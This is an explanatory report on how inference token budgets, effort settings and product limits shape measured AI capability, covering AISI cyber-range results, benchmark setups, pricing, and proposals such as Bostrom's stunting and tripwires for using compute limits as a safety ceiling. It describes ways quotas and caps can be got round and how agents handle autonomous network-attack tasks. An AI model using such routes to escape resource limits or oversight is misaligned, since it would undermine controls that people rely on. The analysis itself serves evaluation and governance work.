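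The budgets were 5 to 30 million tokens per trajectory on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the short cyber exercises and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. These totals include everything the model reads and writes. If each call sends about 100,000 tokens of history, 100 million tokens cover roughly 1,000 calls. On the main benchmarks, each call was limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens at every budget, so the gains at large budgets came from additional calls.

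Two other changes let the agents use these budgets. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced earlier text with a summary. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per trajectory, but a second model ended the run if it judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

The researchers ran each task in the main benchmarks five times under each of two conditions. Without feedback, the agent got the same acknowledgement after every answer and had to decide whether to keep trying. With feedback, it learned whether each answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct one. In the cyber tests, the agent always got feedback. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept the methods simple, so an agent with a better scaffold might achieve more with the same number of tokens.

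### Success as a function of tokens

For trajectory $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if any of the agent's answers was correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first gave a correct answer. Its score at budget $t$ is

$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \kappa_i \leq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The success curve is the average over all trajectories. (On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, $s_i$ is the agent's best score.) One long run therefore also gives a score for every smaller budget.

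The curve can never fall, even when an agent finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. The score at 1 million tokens may also be too low, because it comes from runs with at least 5 million available. An agent trained to work within 1 million might do better, just as models trained with short reasoning limits did.

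The researchers compared results at each benchmark's usual budget with results at the largest budget they tested, to see what evaluators usually miss. The table's last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
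| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little mainly because its usual budget was already large. For each tenfold increase in budget, it improved almost as fast as FrontierMath. HealthBench gained only 0.3 points from 625 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain amounts to about 1.4 of them. The gain also varied widely between models.

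On the short cyber exercises, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. With the 50-million limit, runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at small budgets because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, but eventually rises again as agents spend more tokens on runs that have already gone wrong.

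### When a curve counts as flat

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if it is rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when it reaches the cap. They estimate this rate from the last doubling of the budget:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y$ is the score in percentage points. Since $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.3, a curve is flat if the second half of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

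One or two runs can decide whether the test counts a curve as rising. SWE-Bench Pro has 500 trajectories per model under each condition, so it takes two late successes. FrontierMath has 60, so one is enough. The test also covers only the last doubling of the budget, and a model might still solve a new group of tasks at ten times the cap.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short cyber exercises at 50 million. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were also still improving. On HealthBench, every model's curve flattened before 16,000 tokens. Results on FrontierMath, HLE and SWE-Bench Pro were mixed.

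When a model scores higher with a larger budget, its score at the smaller budget was not its ceiling. AISI's follow-up post, *More compute, more capability*, therefore treats any score as a lower bound if the curve of score against budget is still rising.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. On FrontierMath, the curves of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving on the same problems, so the limit seems to have been in the older models. On The Last Ones, the test classes the curves of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview as flat, but Sonnet 4.5 apparently couldn't get any further, whereas Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

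The protocol can also flatten a curve. Without feedback, 92–100% of trajectories on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the agent kept repeating the same answer, and at most 8% used up the budget. Few SWE-Bench Pro runs therefore show what an agent would do with 30 million tokens. A scaffold that made the agent start over when it got stuck might produce a different curve.

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when extra tokens stop helping a model solve more tasks. It is also looking for ways to predict scores at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. Neither method would remove the doubt about the protocol, because a budget that is large enough for one scaffold may be too small for another.

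### Feedback and separate attempts

Telling an agent whether its answers were correct helped most on HLE. Between the first answer and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer rose by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

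A user who doesn't already know the answers couldn't give such feedback on HLE. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

McFadyen and colleagues also divided each benchmark's largest budget equally among ten trajectories, and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. Compared with one long trajectory, this raised the success rate most on HealthBench, where longer runs achieved almost nothing. The gain was 28 points on HealthBench, 19 on HLE, 6 on TerminalBench, and 3 on both SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath.

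Part of HealthBench's gain may be luck, however. An answer counted as correct here if it scored above 0.38, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers, and its grades differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The researchers argue that grades that are too high and too low cancel out. But they don't fully cancel when the best of ten attempts counts, because one grade that is too high is enough for success.

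Splitting the budget helps only if each part is large enough to make progress. On HLE, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro this took 23 to 30 million. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A cap on the length of each run can therefore limit these models in a way that more runs don't make up for.

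### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model might score higher because it solves new tasks, because it solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or because it solves them more often. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent trajectories, which rules out a single lucky success.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve the tasks within its reach.
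- Reliability is the share of trajectories that succeed on those tasks.

They estimated how each measure changes with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table shows the difference these estimates imply between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
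| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| Short cyber exercises | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| HLE | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Most of the progress came from newer models solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably. The token savings on the cyber exercises were also large, but because newer models solve harder tasks, the models aren't being compared on the same work. On the 27 exercises that every model could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest, so the same cap on output tokens would let it complete about two and a half times as many of these tasks.

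These are averages. AISI's follow-up post notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

Newer models also gain more from extra tokens on several of the benchmarks. On the cyber exercises, the slope of the success curve increased with almost every release. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of computation they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman calls the ability to keep improving "compute extrapolation" and thinks it is fairly recent. The small Qwen model trained with an 8,000-token cap had little of it. If a model has a lot of it, its developer can't assume that its performance at the largest training budget is the best it can do, and Tillman expects this to make evaluations of dangerous capabilities much harder.

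### Simulated attacks on networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of AISI's ranges: The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

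Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens increased the models' progress by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. Switching to newer models increased progress more than raising the budget did. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose almost sixfold over eighteen months of model releases, from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

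The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which Folkerts and colleagues estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The models did much worse on the industrial range, where even the most recent ones averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and none completed more than three.

Those results soon became outdated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI's follow-up post now puts the human time for The Last Ones at roughly 20 hours. According to that post, no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. A cap of 10 million would therefore have kept every model in those tests from finishing, but the results only show that these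 models failed at lower budgets, and a more efficient model might need far fewer tokens.

AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, so the public versions may not do the same.

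Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute. A mistake in the setup had given the model a head start, and the simulation had no security team to respond. Still, the run cost less than the most expensive runs on AISI's short exercises had in March.

### Time horizons under a 2.5-million-token cap

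AISI also tracks progress with time horizons, set at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. It measures them on the short cyber exercises and gives each model only 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon under this cap was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later well above both trends.

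AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, but keeps it because a constant budget makes models from different years comparable and because, without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, AISI may soon be unable to calculate one. Only six exercises take a human expert eight hours or more. Under the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

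The measurements have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The trend is also based on few models, although the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out.

According to AISI's follow-up post, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The same change increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest exercise took 12 hours when AISI described the set in its earlier post.

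The apparent speed of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports doubling times of 40–50 days at the larger budget and 67–91 days at the smaller one.

Tenfold increases in the time a task takes humans also don't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks are similar, some of the early growth in horizons, when the best models were still below half an hour, was easier to achieve than it looked.

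Long tasks suffer most from a token cap. AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber exercises and compared the number of tokens with the human time. The relationship was roughly a power law,

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0,$$

so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. As a rule of thumb, AISI says that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These round numbers rise faster than the formula allows, because even with $a = 1$ an hour-long task would cost only 60 times as much as a one-minute task.

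Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. Mythos Preview, for example, solved exercises that take humans eight hours or more with at most 2.5 million tokens each. AISI also cites a test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software, work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. Human time is therefore a rough guide to the token budget a task needs today, but it doesn't set a minimum.

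### The same model under two setups

An agent's setup sometimes affects its score more than its budget does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a special setup, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that figure from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

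The setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which played at six effort settings (costs are to the nearest thousand dollars):

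| Effort setting | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

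The higher scores did not come from a larger budget. On games that Astra solved under both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted one, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again. Under both setups, Astra cost more overall with no reasoning than at maximum effort.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the threefold improvement in its scores to retained reasoning and compaction. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard setup. OpenAI has an interest in a setup that favours its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the claim that memory matters this much.

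ARC Prize now publishes both scores, because the standard setup treats every company's models alike and the adapted one shows what a model can do with the tools its developer provides. The low-effort row is the most troubling for anyone who wants to use an effort setting to limit capability. Low effort seemed to hold Astra to 17.5% on the standard setup, but Astra scored 98% at the same setting with better memory.

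## The limits that deployed services set

AISI chose the token budgets for its own tests, but customers have to work within limits that the company running the model sets, or that they set themselves to control spending. The table gives examples from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and several OpenAI models.

| Limit | Example | Date | Applies to | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Fable 5.2: 1,000,000 tokens; GPT-6.2 Astra: 1,050,000 | November 2026 | One call | The model can't take in or write any more |
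| Maximum output | 128,000 tokens for both models | November 2026 | One call | Generation stops |
| Effort setting | Low to maximum for both models | November 2026 | One call or message | No fixed limit |
| Task budget | A number of tokens, for Claude models | November 2026 | An agent's whole run | The model should finish, but may continue |
| Rate limit | GPT-5.2: 500,000 to 40 million tokens per minute | December 2025 | An account | Further calls must wait |
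| Subscription quota | GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT Plus: about 5–45 messages per five hours, plus a weekly limit | December 2026 | An account | Work stops until a reset or a purchase |
| Spending cap | Any sum the customer chooses, on GitHub | Late 2026 | An account | Work stops, if the customer chose that option |

### Limits on one call

Claude Fable 5.2 can write up to 128,000 tokens per request, according to Anthropic. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, lists the same maximum for OpenAI's model and a context window that can hold up to 922,000 tokens of input. Both companies count hidden reasoning as output, so a long chain of thought leaves less room for the answer.

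Customers can set a lower maximum, and the software then stops generation there even if the model hasn't finished. OpenAI warns that this can happen before the model has written any visible text, so the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. It suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. A model may therefore score low under a tight maximum only because it ran out of tokens, as Qwen3.5-4B did on AIME with 4,000 tokens.

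Pricing also gives customers a reason to summarise long contexts well before the window is full. If a request to GPT-6.2 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of all its input and raises the output price by half. Input costs up to $2.18 for a request just below the threshold and up to $4.35 for one just above it.

Limits on a single call do little to limit a whole task. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new way for the coding agent Codex to continue past the context window. The model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. Work can also run in parallel. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that, in the company's tests, the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand. One maximum-length reply from each of 1,000 subagents would total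 128 million tokens and cost about $5,100.

### How effort settings work

Fable 5.2 has five effort levels: low, medium, high, extra high and maximum. The level is part of the prompt the model reads. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a model on low effort may still reason at length about a hard problem. Presumably Anthropic trained its models to respond to these levels, much as Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 to respond to a target length, although L1's target was a number of tokens.

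Besides the chain of thought, effort affects how many files the model reads, how much it checks its work and how far it gets through a task before asking the user, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains. In long agent tasks, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or stop early on low effort. An agent that fails on low effort may therefore have stopped too soon on a problem it could have solved.

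Anthropic warns that a given level doesn't produce the same amount of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5. It also changed the default from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so customers who had never chosen a level got a lower one when they switched to Opus 5.5.

A new model can outperform an older one even on low effort. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 on lower effort settings often did better than earlier models on extra high. OpenAI tells subscribers that GPT-6 Astra on low effort can outperform its cheaper model Sol on high. A rule that allowed only low effort would therefore have permitted more capability with each of these new models.

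Customers can't always turn reasoning off. OpenAI's API rejects requests that set the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra to "none". Fable 5.2 controls when and how much it reasons, and customers influence this mainly through the effort setting.

### Scores and costs at different settings

Companies usually publish a model's best scores. OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's highest score across effort levels, and Anthropic reports most of Fable 5.2's results at the highest level available. One exception is the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, where Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 at 49.1% on extra high effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% on medium. Part of that difference could come from the settings.

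For Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises customers to start with high effort, because that level already provides most of the gain in capability. Further gains at higher levels vary by task. Anthropic recommends maximum effort mainly for measuring the most a model can do, but warns that this setting made the older Claude Opus 4.7 overthink some simpler tasks. An evaluator looking for a model's best performance therefore needs to test several levels.

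Higher effort doesn't always cost more over a long task. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort scored higher than low effort and cost less under both setups, apparently because the model needed fewer steps when it reasoned more at each one. The higher setting would therefore have done better under a spending cap.

On a single request, higher effort usually costs more. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, published the cost of having each model draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Since the prompt is very short, dividing the cost by the price of output gives roughly the number of tokens each model wrote:

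| Effort setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37¢, about 3,700 tokens | 11.55¢, about 2,900 tokens |
| Extra high | 33.85¢, about 6,800 tokens | 17.70¢, about 4,400 tokens |
| Maximum | 63.21¢, about 12,600 tokens | 88.71¢, about 22,200 tokens |

The newer model used about a fifth fewer tokens on the high setting and three-quarters more on maximum. These counts come from single drawings, so another attempt might have come out differently.

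### Limits on a run or an account

A task budget gives Claude a target number of tokens for a whole agentic run, including its tool calls. Unlike a maximum output length, this target is shown to the model, so the model can plan its work and finish within the budget. The budget is advisory, and the software doesn't stop a model that goes over it.

Rate limits stop calls only for a short time. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* reports that when GPT-5.2 came out, OpenAI allowed new API customers 500,000 tokens per minute and its largest customers 40 million. At the lower rate, 100 million tokens take 3 hours 20 minutes, while the higher rate cuts this to two and a half minutes, much faster than a single agent could use them.

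Subscription quotas cover longer periods. ChatGPT Plus has one allowance per five-hour window and another per week, and a subscriber must have some of both left to continue. The more expensive Pro plans currently have no five-hour limit. Morph, a software vendor, says that OpenAI publishes no figures for the weekly limits. A message that starts a long task uses more of the allowance than a simple question does, so OpenAI doesn't define the allowance as a fixed number of messages.

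Subscribers can buy credits to keep using the service beyond these quotas, and many can buy a reset that immediately restores both the five-hour and the weekly allowance. OpenAI also gave eligible subscribers three free resets in the five days after GPT-6 Astra's launch. API customers pay per token and have no message quota.

A user might also split a task among several accounts. Anthropic makes this a little harder, because hidden reasoning from Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. The user can still pass files and written summaries to the next account, and these were enough for the coding agents that Belcak and colleagues tested.

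A customer can set a much firmer limit. GitHub's *How model pricing works* explains how to set the budget for additional spending to zero and make the service stop when usage reaches that budget. But the account holder can raise the budget, so this limit protects against an unexpected bill more than against a determined user.

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly explain effort settings and output limits as ways to control cost and speed. They rely on other safeguards against dangerous uses. Anthropic's systems send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse advanced hacking tasks and monitors how people use it. These safeguards depend on the content of a request, whereas a token limit applies equally to harmless and dangerous long tasks.

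### A subscription quota in tokens

To compare a quota with a 100-million-token trajectory, one has to estimate how many tokens a message uses. Vaughan (2026), in *The Complete Codex CLI Pricing Guide*, did this in April for the older GPT-5.4, assuming 8,000 tokens per message and three five-hour windows a day. The result, 2.4 to 12 million tokens a week, also implies a five-day working week. With the same assumptions, the December quota for GPT-6 Astra on Plus gives

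$$(5 \text{ to } 45) \times 15 \times 8{,}000 = 0.6 \text{ to } 5.4 \text{ million tokens a week}.$$

At that rate, a trajectory of 100 million tokens would take between 19 weeks and just over three years.

However, a message that sets an agent to work uses far more than 8,000 tokens. AISI's totals include the history that the scaffold resends with every call, so one message that leads to 50 calls of 100,000 tokens uses 5 million tokens. Twenty such messages use 100 million. Even at five messages per five-hour window, that takes 20 hours. The weekly limit would probably stop the run sooner, but OpenAI doesn't publish it in tokens.

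Credits allow a better comparison. For a million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges 200 credits for new input, 10 for cached input and 1,000 for output. Cached input is text that the system has recently processed and can reuse, such as the history of an agent's run. Suppose a trajectory has 1,000 calls, each with 96,000 cached tokens, 3,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It then costs

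$$96 \times 10 + 3 \times 200 + 1 \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}560 \text{ credits},$$

or about $102 at 4 cents per credit. Output is 1% of the tokens and 39% of the cost. Without caching, the same trajectory would cost $832. The table repeats the calculation for four models, using OpenAI's earlier credit rates for GPT-6 Astra and the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* for that model. It leaves out charges for storing text in the cache, which might add about $20.

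| Model | 100 million tokens, mostly cached | 100 million tokens, no caching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | $176 | $1,040 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | $102 | $832 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $104 | $1,040 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | $83 | $832 |

A trajectory with GPT-6 Astra would therefore cost nearly nine times the $20 monthly price of Plus. OpenAI seems unlikely to include many of them in the plan. But anyone willing to spend one or two hundred dollars can buy the tokens for one, so a quota restricts casual users much more than an organised group.

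### What a fixed sum buys

With the mix of tokens in this example, $100 bought about 57 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra in September. In November it bought about 98 million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra, mainly because OpenAI had cut the price of cached input by 60%. OpenAI also processes batches of requests at half price for customers who can wait.

The cost of a given level of performance fell faster than token prices. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, and cost less than a third as much to run. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, it scored 9 points higher, also at less than a third of the cost. Token prices fell by only 20–60%, so the newer model must also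 have needed fewer tokens, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports.

Smaller models have become cheaper too. GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on the LifeVal evaluation at about a seventh of the cost, and it costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. So a budget that was too small for one model may be enough for a cheaper successor.

These figures don't establish a yearly rate. The two Astra releases were eleven weeks apart, and if costs kept falling threefold every eleven weeks, they would fall about 200-fold in a year. OpenAI also chose which benchmarks to announce, and costs on other tasks may have fallen less. Still, to keep a spending cap from allowing better performance on Agents' Last Exam than it did in September, a company would have had to cut the cap by more than two-thirds by mid-November.

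Even models with the same price per token can differ greatly in what they achieve for the same money. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, excluding nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable 5.2. Differences in caching could explain some of the cost difference, but most of it probably comes from the number of tokens each model used. The two models may also use different amounts of computation per token, especially if Astra runs its layers more than once, as Raschka thinks likely.

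### Open weights and internal use

With open-weight models, whoever runs the model sets the limits. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* describes one hosting company's settings for models such as Alibaba's Qwen3. Customers can choose an effort level and a maximum output, or add a short command to the prompt to turn Qwen3's reasoning off. Someone who downloads the weights can ignore these settings, use software to force the model to continue reasoning, and run as many copies as their hardware allows. They pay for hardware and electricity, and no provider can enforce a quota. The model's context window still matters, but the operator can build a scaffold that handles tasks too long to fit in it.

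Providers of closed models change their limits often. The five-hour window returned to the Plus plan on 25 August 2026, according to Morph. GPT-6.2 Astra's lower credit rates replaced GPT-6 Astra's less than three months after GPT-6 Astra launched. A customer's results from one date may therefore reflect limits that no longer apply.

Product limits also don't show what a company can do with its own models. OpenAI ran some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra in a research environment and notes that the results may differ slightly from the public product's. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment. Employees who use a model internally need not have the same quotas, prices or effort settings as customers. The unreleased model behind OpenAI's mathematical results had a budget that Willison put at just under $2,000 per problem. At GPT-6 Astra's prices and the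 token mix used above, that would buy about 1.1 billion tokens, eleven times the largest budget in AISI's published tests.

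## Whether an inference limit can serve as a safety ceiling

The idea of limiting an AI's computing resources to make it safer is older than large language models, and the people who first wrote about it saw some of its problems.

### Earlier proposals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed ways to control an AI far more intelligent than people. One is what he called stunting, which means running the AI on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting the data it receives. Bostrom thought the right amount would be hard to find, according to a summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Too much stunting leaves just another piece of "dumb" software, and too little leaves an AI that can overcome the restriction. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, adds that methods like this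 mostly gain time, because someone less careful may build an AI without them.

Bostrom also suggested "ability tripwires", where developers test the AI regularly and shut it down if it gets close to a dangerous level of ability. An inference budget can work as a safety ceiling only if developers combine it with these tripwires, because they don't know what the model can do within the budget until they test it.

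In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed giving an AI no more computing resources than a human brain has. They cited Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most $10^{17}$ operations per second. They suggested a working memory with room for two or three pointers to stored information, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, since the AI could then keep a copy of Wikipedia.

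These limits fit current models badly. A model with 100 billion active parameters does about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token, so a limit of $10^{17}$ operations per second would let it process 500,000 tokens per second, or 100 million in 200 seconds. The storage limit, however, would rule the model out, because its parameters take up 100 gigabytes even at one byte each.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves thought that a cap on operations wasn't enough. The brain's methods aren't necessarily efficient, so an AI with better algorithms could achieve more than a person with the same number of operations. It might also buy extra computing power online. They also acknowledged that an AI under such heavy restrictions might not be generally intelligent at all.

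The researcher Eric Drexler put more emphasis on the task. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), Drexler described AI systems as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed this into a picture of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a particular job, rather than a single agent with open-ended goals. Drexler argued that restricting the resources and information a service receives constrains what it can do, even if nobody understands how it works inside. Today's general-purpose agents fit this picture only partly, because a token limit bounds their resources but users can give them almost any task.

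### How law and policy treat inference

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if developers used more than $10^{25}$ operations to train it. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, explains that the total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Inference therefore counts when a developer uses it to produce training data, but not when a customer uses it to solve a problem.

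Regulators could also look at how much computation a model uses to answer a prompt. The article considers this impractical because companies rarely publish the figures, new techniques keep changing them, and researchers know less about how they relate to a model's abilities. It recommends using a training compute threshold to pick out models for further scrutiny.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, warned in February 2025 that longer reasoning could break this approach. Ord's essay for Forethought offered a rule of thumb for comparing models, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

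$$\text{effective orders} = \text{orders of training} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of inference}.$$

A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference would then perform like one trained with $10^{24 + 0.7 \times 4} = 10^{26.8}$. It could stay below the EU's threshold and still match models far above it. Ord also argued that adding inference to the threshold would make regulation harder, because the threshold would depend on how someone uses a model, whereas the existing rules identify dangerous models.

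Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, an October report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), kept the example but drew the milder conclusion that training thresholds become less reliable but regulators needn't abandon them. The most capable models will probably still need a lot of training, and extra inference often stops helping after a while. Ord suggested a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though this would make the rules less clear. Another option is to regulate models by what they can do in tests with large inference budgets. The EU's law would allow that, and its Code of Practice already requires developers to take inference into account.

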